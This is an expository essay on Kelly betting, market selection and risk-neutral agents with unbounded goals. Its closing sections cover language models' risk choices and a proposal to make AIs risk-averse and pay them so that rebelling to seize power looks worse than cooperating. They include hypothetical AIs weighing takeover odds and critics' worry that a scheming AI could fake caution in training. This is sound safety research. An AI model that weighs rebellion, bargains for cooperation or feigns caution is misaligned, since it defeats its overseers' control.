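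Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use a similar model of private coin bets to dispute a 1991 argument by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann. The 1991 argument was that overconfident investors could prosper as a group even though almost all of them fall behind, because the wealth of a lucky few grows so fast. Blume and Easley show that this conclusion depends on letting the number of investors go to infinity before the number of rounds does. With any fixed number of investors, the overconfident group's share tends to zero. They call the calculation with infinitely many investors a mathematical artifact, since no real economy has infinitely many people.

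They are right about the very long run, but the example with a million gamblers is finite, and the reckless group is far ahead after 20 rounds. It stays ahead only while it is large enough to include someone who has won every bet. A million all-in gamblers can expect to have a survivor for about 27 rounds. To have one after 100 rounds, the group would need about 15 billion trillion members.

### When investors set the odds themselves

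A casino's odds stay the same no matter how rich a gambler becomes. In a financial market, investors buy from one another, and their demand moves prices. An investor who is right about the odds will gradually own more of the market and push prices closer to what those odds justify, leaving less profit for anyone who knows them.

Blume and Easley describe a simple market of this kind, in which one contract pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. All investors have logarithmic utility and save the same fraction of their wealth, so each divides those savings between the two contracts in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. The price of each contract is then the average probability that investors assign to its outcome, weighted by their wealth.

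Suppose two investors start with equal wealth. Ann correctly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben thinks it is fair. The heads contract starts at 55 cents. Each toss multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if it lands heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if it lands tails. The Kelly stake multiplies wealth by the same factors at even money. After 100 tosses with the typical 60 heads, Ann is 7.5 times as rich as Ben and owns 88% of the total, and the price has risen to about 59 cents. Ann now makes little profit on each dollar because the price is nearly right, but her share keeps growing because Ben keeps losing.

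The investors' shares change in the same way as the probabilities someone assigns to two theories about the coin and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. If nobody in the market knows the true odds, the investor whose beliefs are closest to them, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ends up with everything, and prices settle at that investor's mistaken odds.

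Ann succeeds in this example because of her beliefs, since Ben has the same attitude to risk. In 1992, Blume and Easley compared investors who follow arbitrary rules for saving and investing. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains the result. If one investor's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share in all circumstances, that investor eventually owns the whole market. An investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs has such a rule if nobody else saves a larger fraction of their wealth.

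A rational investor with a different attitude to risk can therefore lose to an irrational one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even odds. An investor with η = 2 who knows this stakes 10.1% of wealth, and typical wealth grows by 1.5% a toss. A logarithmic investor who wrongly believes the chance of heads is 58% stakes 16%, and typical wealth grows by 1.9%. The second investor pulls ahead as long as the odds stay near even.

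This is the market result most favorable to Kelly, and it depends on everyone reinvesting the same fraction of their wealth. Investors can then gain share only by choosing a faster-growing portfolio. Harriet, who chose a slower one because she disliked risk, cannot make up the difference by spending less.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

People choose how much to spend, and their attitude to risk also affects that choice. Sandroni showed in 2000 that when equally patient investors choose how much to save, the market favors those with correct beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) reaches the same conclusion for a broad class of economies. Investors in these economies live forever and weight each period's utility by a discount factor β. If β = 0.95, an investor gives next year's utility 95% of the weight of this year's.

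The result requires complete markets, meaning that investors can bet on every event they might disagree about. It also requires a bounded economy, in which the total available to consume stays between fixed positive limits. Investors in such a market buy claims on future consumption until the last dollar spent on each claim brings the same expected utility. For any two investors i and j, this implies

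u_i′(c_i)/u_j′(c_j) = k · (β_j/β_i)^t · (P_j/P_i),

where c is consumption in period t, P is the probability that each investor gave in advance to the events that have happened by then, and k is a constant.

Suppose j is as patient as i and has more accurate beliefs. Then P_j/P_i grows without limit, so the left-hand side must too. Nobody can consume more than the total, so j's marginal utility can't fall to zero. i's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if i's consumption shrinks toward zero. The argument assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, but it doesn't otherwise depend on the shape of the utility curves.

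An investor's prospects thus depend on a single index,

ln β − D(P‖Q),

where P now stands for the true odds and Q for the odds the investor believes in. Anyone with less than the highest index in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. Patience can make up for mistakes. An investor who thinks the 60/40 coin is fair, and has β = 0.98, has an index of −0.040. One who knows the true odds but has β = 0.95 has an index of −0.051, so the patient and mistaken investor ends up with everything. The process is slow, however. If each period lasts a year and both have logarithmic utility, the patient investor needs about 420 years to go from half of total consumption to 99%.

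The index leaves out risk aversion because investors adjust their saving. If two investors have the same patience and the same correct beliefs, but one has risk aversion η = 1 and the other η = 2, then when good or bad times change the first investor's consumption by a small percentage, the second's changes by half as much. In an economy without long-run growth or decline, these differences go in both directions and don't build up. The more cautious investor's portfolio grows more slowly, but that investor also spends a smaller part of it.

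Logarithmic investors had an advantage in the 1992 model because all investors saved at the same rate. When investors in a bounded economy can choose how much to save, Harriet can keep a share of the market without changing her tastes.

### What growth does to the result

Real economies have grown for two centuries, and growth gives risk aversion a role again. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, analyzes a market in which some investors are wrong about the economy's growth rate, and finds that survival depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley work out a simple version for CRRA investors. If the logarithm of total consumption grows by γ a period, the index becomes

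ln β − D(P‖Q) + (1 − η)γ.

The last term is zero for a logarithmic investor. With growth of 3% a year, it adds 0.015 for an investor with η = ½ and subtracts 0.03 for a more cautious one with η = 2. Believing that the 60/40 coin is fair subtracts only 0.02. So among equally patient investors, a logarithmic investor who thinks the coin is fair outlasts the cautious investor even if the cautious one knows the true odds. An investor with η = ½ and correct beliefs outlasts both, despite staking more than the growth-maximizing amount. If the economy shrank every year, the cautious investor would have the advantage.

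Blume and Easley warn against reading this as a reward for taking risks, since the same thing would happen in an economy with no uncertainty. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later. Someone with η = 2 puts a low value on extra consumption later, when they will already have plenty, so they spend more now than someone with η = ½, who is more willing to wait. CRRA utility uses one number for both attitude to risk and willingness to postpone spending, but an agent could be very cautious about risk and still be willing to postpone all its spending.

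An agent that wants share for its own sake has little reason to spend anything before the end. It would gain on ordinary investors just by saving more than they do, even with an unremarkable portfolio.

Markets don't select for accurate beliefs in every economy. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, find that among investors who differ only in their beliefs, this selection occurs if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, and that the result can't be extended much further. Selection can also fail when investors have no way to bet on their disagreement. In an example from Blume and Easley, two equally patient investors with η = ½ can buy only one asset. One correctly believes that it doubles their money each period, and the other believes that it triples it. The optimist therefore saves more, and both earn the same return on their savings. By the tenth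 period, the investor with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of their combined wealth. If they could also trade a contract on the asset's return, the optimist would lose money on it and eventually vanish.

### Strategies that protect a share against anyone

In the related field of evolutionary finance, researchers look for a strategy that keeps its share of the market whatever other investors do. They assume nothing about what those investors want or believe. Their models usually have assets that pay out after one period and then disappear, with prices that depend on investors' demand.

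In the basic model, everyone reinvests all their wealth, and the strategy is to divide it among the assets in proportion to each one's expected share of total payouts. If one asset is expected to produce 60% of all payouts, the investor puts 60% into it, whatever its price. This resembles Kelly's advice to divide a bankroll among the runners in a race according to their chances. Zhitlukhin (2020), in *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach a large wealth level*, proves that, under additional assumptions about how payouts grow, no other investor in the market reaches very high levels of wealth proportionally faster on average. As with the 1992 result, it matters that everyone saves at the same rate, so nobody can gain an advantage by spending less.

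Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2020), in *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, let investors hold some of their wealth in cash. They prove that exactly one strategy ensures that the expected logarithm of an investor's share of total wealth never falls from one period to the next, whatever the others do. The investor's share then stays above some positive level forever. If everyone adopts the strategy, nobody can raise their expected share by switching to another, and all shares stay constant. Unlike in the model without cash, the strategy depends on how much wealth the other investors have.

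The guarantee applies to share, not wealth. Drokin and Zhitlukhin point out that the expected logarithm of the investor's wealth may fall even while the expected logarithm of the share does not. An investor can therefore keep a share of the market while typically getting poorer. That is acceptable to someone whose goal is share, but not to someone who has to pay bills.

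## How a risk-neutral agent with unbounded goals would accumulate

Increasingly rare jackpots can justify staking everything forever only if the goal has no upper limit, which rules out share. We can return to Forethought's paperclip AI, assuming that each unit of resources makes one more paperclip and that the AI knows this.

A risk-neutral agent with unbounded goals stakes everything on every toss of the 60/40 coin, like the all-in gambler in Samuelson's argument. After 20 tosses, it has about one chance in 27,000 of having a million times its original wealth, and it values that chance as much as a guaranteed 38 times its original wealth.

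This plan works only if the AI eventually stops. Stopping after 21 tosses has a higher expected value than stopping after 20, and 22 is better still, so there is no best number of tosses. But an AI that never stops will lose everything with probability one and never make a paperclip. It needs a deadline, or some other reason to turn its resources into paperclips.

Almost certain ruin doesn't show that the AI has made a mistake. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Kelly investors would win an evolutionary competition. Wei Dai replied that Kelly investors would dominate most possible worlds, while investors who maximize expected returns would dominate a few extremely rich ones. He asked why anyone should care more about the majority of worlds than about the few rich ones. An agent that counts paperclips across all possible worlds, weighted by probability, would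 care more about the rich ones.

### The St. Petersburg game and tiny probabilities

The St. Petersburg game creates a similar problem with stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher James M. Joyce's observation that a player who assigns the game infinite value prefers it to any prize they could win, because every prize is finite. Such a player could win a billion paperclips and hand them back for another turn.

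Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, since no bank could cover every prize. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41 to a player who is risk-neutral in money. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the problem returns if the player thinks there is any chance that the bank can cover every prize, because infinity multiplied by a small positive probability is still infinity.

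A risk-neutral agent would bet everything on each toss of the 60/40 coin even if prizes are finite. The Stanford web page *The Kelly Criterion* dismisses the St. Petersburg paradox as "a dull affair" because real rewards are finite, but calls Kelly's coin game shocking. To cover ten all-in tosses, a bank needs only about a thousand times the player's starting money.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of attractive trades can lead to an absurd result. You are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance that your ticket works is less than one in 10^21.

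"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that any way of ranking gambles that trade probability against the size of the payoff must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. A reckless ranking gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough. A timid one sometimes refuses a slight drop in probability for any improvement in the payoff, however large. An inconsistent one ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C. An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when it places no upper limit on value.

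An agent can be reckless without being risk-neutral. If each trade multiplied your extra years by ten and your utility were the logarithm of one plus the number of extra years, you would stop after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of holding a working ticket. But logarithmic utility is unbounded, so the devil could keep you trading by squaring the number of years each time instead.

A limit on value has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a limit can make the best action depend on events in distant places and times that nobody can affect. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) calls the reckless view "fanaticism" and examines this argument for it.

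Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless agents would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one, but are unsure how much this would matter in ordinary situations. This preference makes an AI with unbounded goals harder to predict, because the AI might ignore the coin and spend everything on a remote possibility in physics that would allow unlimited paperclips.

### When a linear goal leads to caution

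The conclusion that the AI would stake everything depends on several assumptions. One is that resources never have diminishing returns. In Forethought's square-root example, diminishing returns made the AI cautious, but milder ones barely reduce its bet. If paperclips grow with resources raised to the power 0.9, the AI still stakes 97% of its wealth on the 60/40 coin. If they grow with the logarithm of resources, it follows Kelly's rule.

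These stakes are the same at every level of wealth only if returns keep diminishing in the same way. Ore might become harder to extract on one planet, while a second planet with similar ore would yield as many paperclips as the first. An AI choosing between gambles over hundreds of planets would then be close to risk-neutral in planets, even if it was cautious about how to use each one. Returns can also increase. An AI that has $600,000 and needs a $1 million factory to make any paperclips has reason to accept even an unfavorable bet that might win it the other $400,000.

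A finite reachable universe limits what the AI can own, even if its goal is unbounded. Suppose it starts with one part in 2^30, or about a billionth, of everything within reach, and can bet on the 60/40 coin a fixed number of times. At even odds, a dollar payable only after a particular sequence of n tosses costs 1/2^n dollars. The AI should therefore buy the sequences with the most heads, which are the most likely, until it runs out of money. It ends up owning everything if there are enough heads and nothing if there are too few, apart from a partial payout at the borderline. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) derives such solutions for a broad class of utility functions and shows that the best plan depends on the number of heads, not their order.

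| Tosses available | Best first stake | Expected final share of everything within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 0.00002% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.002% |
| 500 | 27% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 99.9% |

The AI is equally risk-neutral in paperclips in every row. With 30 tosses, it can reach the ceiling only by winning them all. With 2,000, it bets less than a Kelly investor would, because it has plenty of time to reach the ceiling and the main danger is losing its money on the way. A Kelly investor would typically need about 1,030 tosses to multiply their wealth by 2^30, so the ceiling makes the AI cautious only when it has roughly that many tosses or more.

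The same thing happens on a small scale in Haghani and Dewey's game with a $250 limit. In *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, Gwern calculated the best strategy for a player who is risk-neutral in money. With the starting $25 and one to three tosses left, this player bets everything. With 150 tosses left, the best first bet is about $3, less than the $5 Kelly bet. With 300 tosses, the best strategy wins $246.61 on average.

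Limits on borrowing can also make the AI look moderate. Take the stock for which the Kelly stake was 125% of wealth. If the AI cannot borrow, it can invest only 100%, and its wealth typically grows three percentage points a year faster than it would in the safe asset, barely less than the Kelly investor's gain. If it can borrow an amount equal to its wealth, that gain falls to two points, and if it can borrow one and a half times its wealth, the gain falls to zero.

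However, some investments are so risky that an investor can lose everything without borrowing. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022), an essay on the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gives the example of call options that pay out only if a stock rises a lot. If the options are fairly priced, someone who maximizes expected wealth could keep buying them. They would most likely lose everything quickly, with a vanishingly small chance of becoming the richest person in the world.

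The AI may also have few large favorable bets available. If the most anyone will accept on the coin is $10, an AI with $1,000 can stake only 1% of its wealth, however little it minds risk. As it gets richer, its trades move prices against it, and fewer people can take the other side. A rich AI might therefore look cautious only because no available bet is large enough to threaten its wealth.

A risk-neutral agent could judge a single enormous bet very differently from a Kelly investor. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI that is risk-neutral in resources thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice.

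The AI should still stake everything on the present toss if it expects a better bet later that has no size limit. If the later bet will multiply all its money by ten, it will also multiply every gain or loss on the present toss by ten. If the later bet has a size limit, the AI should keep just enough money to take full advantage of it. Suppose the AI has $100 and can toss the 60/40 coin once, and that it will then get a safe chance to multiply up to $50 by ten. It should stake $50 on the coin and keep $50 for the second opportunity. This gives it $560 on average, compared with $390 if it stakes everything on the coin and $550 if it stakes nothing.

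### Many copies with one goal

A developer can run many copies of an AI. Forethought distinguishes copies that care only about resources they receive themselves from copies that care equally about resources going to any copy. Copies that want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, are the second kind.

Suppose 1,000 such copies start with $100 each, and each repeatedly bets everything on its own 60/40 coin. After ten tosses, about six of them have $102,400 each and the rest have nothing. The chance that all 1,000 end with nothing is only about 0.2%, and the group's total is usually fairly close to the expected $619,000. This doesn't last, because after 14 tosses the expected number of survivors is below one, and after 20 there is only a 4% chance that anyone has money left.

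The copies can avoid this by pooling their money after every toss and dividing it equally. About 600 of the 1,000 coins land heads each time, give or take 15, so the pool grows by about 20%. After 20 tosses, its expected value is 38.3 times the starting sum and its typical value is 38.1 times. Pooling makes the typical outcome almost as good as the expected one, without increasing expected wealth.

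A group that wanted to maximize growth would therefore behave almost exactly like one that was risk-neutral in resources.

| Copies in the pool | Share of the pool staked to maximize growth | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 38% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 20% |

Even ten copies can get three quarters of the 20% expected growth. The growth-maximizing pool always holds back a little money in case every coin lands tails, but with 1,000 copies the chance of that is 0.4^1000, so the reserve is negligible.

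All of this assumes the coins are independent, but copies of the same AI might share a mistaken belief and lose together. Suppose a large pool of copies has a 1% chance in each round that all their bets fail at once, and otherwise gets its usual 20% growth. A group that is risk-neutral in resources still stakes everything, and has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A group that maximizes growth stakes 94% of its resources each round, so it always has something left.

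Risk-averse agents may also take more risk when there are many copies of them. Each copy might turn down a favorable bet alone but prefer that all of them accept, because the combined result is much safer. Forethought notes that this argument doesn't apply to CARA agents, because they fall under Samuelson's theorem about repeated bets.

### Bankman-Fried's case for betting more than Kelly

In December 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, argued on Twitter that people who plan to give their money away should take more risk than Kelly's rule allows. *On Kelly and altruism*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reproduces much of the thread. Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and being offered a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly's rule, he would stake about $10,000. He said he would probably stake about $50,000, because his utility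 was close to linear in money.

He wouldn't want 10,000 new cars if he won, but he would donate the money, and the world's problems were enormous. He estimated that malaria killed 400,000 people a year and that preventing each death cost about $5,000, so malaria alone could absorb $2 billion a year. Adding other causes brought the total into the trillions. He therefore suggested maximizing the expected logarithm of W + $1 trillion, where W is the donor's own wealth. When W is much smaller than $1 trillion, this is almost the same as maximizing expected W.

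The mathematics is right for a small donor making a few bets. Viswanathan's method implies that someone with $100,000 and this utility function should bet everything on each toss of the 60/40 coin if there are at most 22 tosses. With more tosses, a winning streak could make the donor's money large even compared with a trillion dollars, so they should start more cautiously. In Viswanathan's example, with outside wealth of 1,000 times the stake and 25 tosses, the best first bet is about 66% of the stake.

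A donor with linear utility would have staked the whole $100,000 on Bankman-Fried's bet. Bankman-Fried's reason for keeping half was that a donor who loses everything can never bet again. That is a good reason only if later opportunities have a size limit or require a minimum stake.

*On Kelly and altruism* objects to the trillion-dollar figure. It argues that a donor who wants total donations to grow as fast as possible should compare their money with what other donors have, not with the size of the problems. Such a donor should bet boldly while their money is a small part of the pool, and more cautiously as it becomes a large part. For a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation, the size of the problems does matter, because it affects what the next dollar can buy. The amount others are already spending matters too, since they may have paid for the best opportunities.

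Suppose a donor with $10 billion can bet once on the 60/40 coin and has utility equal to the logarithm of all the money available for the cause. The best stake is 22% of the donor's wealth if other donors have $1 billion, 40% if they have $10 billion, and all of it if they have $1 trillion. The argument for ignoring risk was therefore much weaker for Bankman-Fried as a billionaire than for someone with $100,000, unless the causes he cared about had trillions from other sources.

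He also argued that donors to a cause form a single portfolio, because a child with malaria doesn't care who pays for treatment. Like copies of an AI, donors with a shared goal can each take more risk than they could alone, if their bets are independent. Donors who all made their money in crypto, for example, could lose it at the same time.

Bankman-Fried kept to his view when the stakes were much larger. In an interview quoted in Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Rob Wiblin said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for personal purposes but "not so crazy" for altruistic ones, and Bankman-Fried agreed. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization where Wiblin worked, later withdrew its endorsement of Bankman-Fried as a role model.

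In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know the offer was real, but he accepted the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

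Ten rounds of this game raise the expected number of Earths from 1 to about 1.22, but leave only a 1 in 840 chance that anything survives. The argument about small donors doesn't support playing, because our Earth is not a small part of a larger pool. Accepting the game requires the much stronger assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of Earths, without limit. Later in the interview, Bankman-Fried acknowledged a problem with unbounded value. He said that expected-value reasoning goes wrong when infinite happiness is possible, and that he knew of nobody with a satisfactory answer.

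Haghani and White accept that people are entitled to their own attitudes to risk, but say that Bankman-Fried's stated preferences would almost surely bankrupt anyone who acted on them. They asked how much of their wealth people would put into an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. They think most affluent people would choose between 0.1% and 1%, while someone risk-neutral in wealth would put in everything. Kelly's rule gives about 1%, so by that estimate most affluent people would bet no more than the Kelly amount. Haghani and White also complain that discussions of Bankman-Fried confuse a utilitarian's measure of welfare with the utility functions economists use to describe choices about money.

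Cowen returned to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). The title's advice has a practical basis, since lenders and customers have good reason to keep their money away from someone they know is willing to stake everything on a 51% chance.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The fraud makes the collapse a poor test of all-in betting. The theory assumes that gamblers stake their own money, but someone who secretly uses other people's money can keep the winnings and leave them with much of the loss. That can make a bad bet attractive to someone whatever their attitude to risk. A utilitarian would also have needed to count the harm to customers, which might have made the bets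 unfavorable even in expectation.

Someone who repeatedly stakes everything expects to lose it almost every time, but believes that the rare successes are worth it. Even a bankruptcy without fraud therefore wouldn't show whether the strategy was a mistake.

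## Risk attitudes in AI systems and in AIs that invest for people

The all-in paperclip AI is hypothetical, but people already let language models make risky decisions, some of them about money. Researchers have begun to measure how these models handle risk, and some want developers to make future AIs deliberately cautious about resources.

### How language models choose between gambles

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, asked models to choose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no value outside the test. A model's certainty equivalent is the payment at which it stops preferring the gamble. A model that maximizes expected tokens prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but has no reason to prefer it to 10, so its certainty equivalent is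 about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value and pick the larger number. Older models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the options together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers however the researchers reworded the question. Claude Opus 5 varied much more. (The paper's text calls it the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite.)

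Some of these models become more cautious when the prizes are large sums of money. In a second test, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the expected value each model priced the gamble. The last column gives the η at which a CRRA agent would choose the same price if the gamble were all it owned.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Equivalent η at $10 million |
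|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |

At $10 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 price the gamble much as a Kelly bettor would, and Claude Sonnet 5 is close to Samuelson's Harriet. But no single η fits any of the four models, because a CRRA agent with no other wealth would apply the same discount at every scale. Mikaelson and colleagues note that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found a similar increase in caution as the stakes rose among people who gambled for real money. A model that an investor tries out on a small account may therefore behave differently with a large one.

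The description of a bad outcome also affects models' choices. In realistic scenarios where a low result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models were cautious however the researchers worded the question. Where a low result just meant less revenue or fewer trips, small changes in wording shifted their choices.

Training seems to account for some of the caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher score on ethics was associated with 2% to 8% less appetite for risk. This is consistent with the trend toward neutrality in the token test, since a model can choose by expected value when nothing is at stake and still be cautious with $10 million.

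Tests in which models choose the size of a bet are closer to Kelly's problem. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), players guessed which of two types of box hid a coin and staked a share of their points. DeepSeek and one of the GPT models staked about 90% whatever the mix of boxes. People staked about a quarter at weak odds, such as a 6 to 4 mix, and more as the odds improved. If a correct guess wins the amount staked and the points carry over, the Kelly stake at 6 to 4 is 20%, so people bet much closer to it than those two models. However, people often picked the less likely box, and both models matched or beat people's total scores.

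### A season of football bets

In a real market, a bettor has to estimate the chance of winning before choosing a stake. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on betting through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model started with £220 and decades of match data, and could write its own prediction software. On each of 120 matchdays, it saw bookmakers' actual odds, placed its bets and then received the results. Its score was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, which Kelly's rule maximizes.

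Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% over its five runs. Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and several models went broke in at least one run. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 a collection of research papers on sports betting did not help.

The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5%, which may have made it very hard to find a profitable bet, but this only partly excuses the losses. The Kelly stake is zero for a bettor with no advantage, and the rules required only one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny. A model that bet one penny each time could have lost at most £1.20, or about half a percent of its bankroll, and would have beaten every model's average.

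Grady and colleagues found that the models were poor at allowing for errors in their own estimates. Thorp warned human investors about the same mistake and advised them to bet less than the calculated stake. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models judge their own forecasts than of their taste for risk. The results also show that an AI can know Kelly's formula and still bet far too much. Models released since early 2026 may judge their forecasts better.

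### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

An AI willing to bet everything on a coin weighted in its favor might also risk everything to seize power. Forethought proposes that developers train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, and then pay them. If an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, it could spend its wages on them, so it would have something to lose by rebelling.

In the main example, an AI has CARA utility with α = 0.01 per dollar. It believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also believes there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. CARA utility can't exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5, however much there is to win. Cooperation is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI therefore cooperates if

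e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, or x > 100 ln 51 ≈ $393.

Forethought rounds this to an offer of about $394. An AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year would value a wage of about 10 cents a day at the same amount.

In general, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment must exceed

(1/α) · ln(p/(p − q)).

If the chance that people pay (p) is 90% and the chance that rebellion succeeds (q) is still 50%, an offer of $82 is enough. The required offer rises without limit as q approaches p. If q is at least as high as p, no offer will work when the prize for rebelling is large enough.

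A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. If it thought it was only 51% likely to receive its share, it would want 98%. Forethought calculates that the risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to complete a task that lowered its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, while the CARA AI would do it for $1.99.

Logarithmic utility would not be cautious enough. Suppose that failure leaves an AI with $100 and success leaves it with $10^20. An AI with Kelly's risk attitude would value an even chance of each at the square root of their product, which is $100 billion. An AI with η = 2 would accept a guaranteed total of about $200 instead, but the amount it required would rise with its wealth. If failure left it with $1 million, it would want about $2 million. A CARA agent's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't change as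 it gets richer. This also makes CARA easier to train, because developers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI already owns or expects to receive.

The exact value of α matters less than one might expect. At α = 0.000001, the price in the main example is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable AI. But too much caution can also make an AI steal. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but at any α above about 0.07 it steals.

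### Caution learned at low stakes

Developers can't train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it with small prizes and hope that the caution carries over to large ones. Without such training, none of the models in the $10 million test comes close to CARA. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would price that gamble at barely more than its worst outcome of $5 million, but Claude Sonnet 5, the most cautious of the models, priced it at about $7.6 million.

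In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it choices with imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. One option resembled cooperating, with a good chance of a modest prize, and another resembled rebelling, with a lower chance of an enormous one.

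| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked examples | about 70% |

The researchers found similar effects in four other models. The increase is large for such simple methods, but a model that picks the reckless option about three times in ten offers little protection if it gets many chances to rebel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe.

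In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried teaching models a personality instead of answers. They wrote short first-person descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to act as if the description were always in front of them. When the researchers changed the test's format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time. The same models trained with earlier methods did so 46% to 57% of the time. But on two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better, and one character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to the point where an agent with α = 0.01 would be indifferent.

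All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as an unintended side effect that needs more study. It could affect wealth accumulation, since an impatient agent saves less.

In these experiments, models with no known plan to rebel made hypothetical choices. Critics of the proposal doubt that the results would carry over to an AI that already has its own goals and is clever enough to fake caution during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and quick to teach, so developers might instill it before an AI becomes capable of scheming. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously between gambles after a single pass through 32 examples. That supports the claim about speed, but risk aversion learned so quickly might also be easy to undo.

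Another objection is that developers who could reliably give an AI cautious preferences could give it good ones instead. The proposal's defenders see caution as a backup in case developers try to give it good preferences and fail. Caution is also easier to achieve, because an AI can value the wrong things and still be safe to deal with. For example, an AI that wants paperclips wouldn't need a different goal if it would settle for a few.

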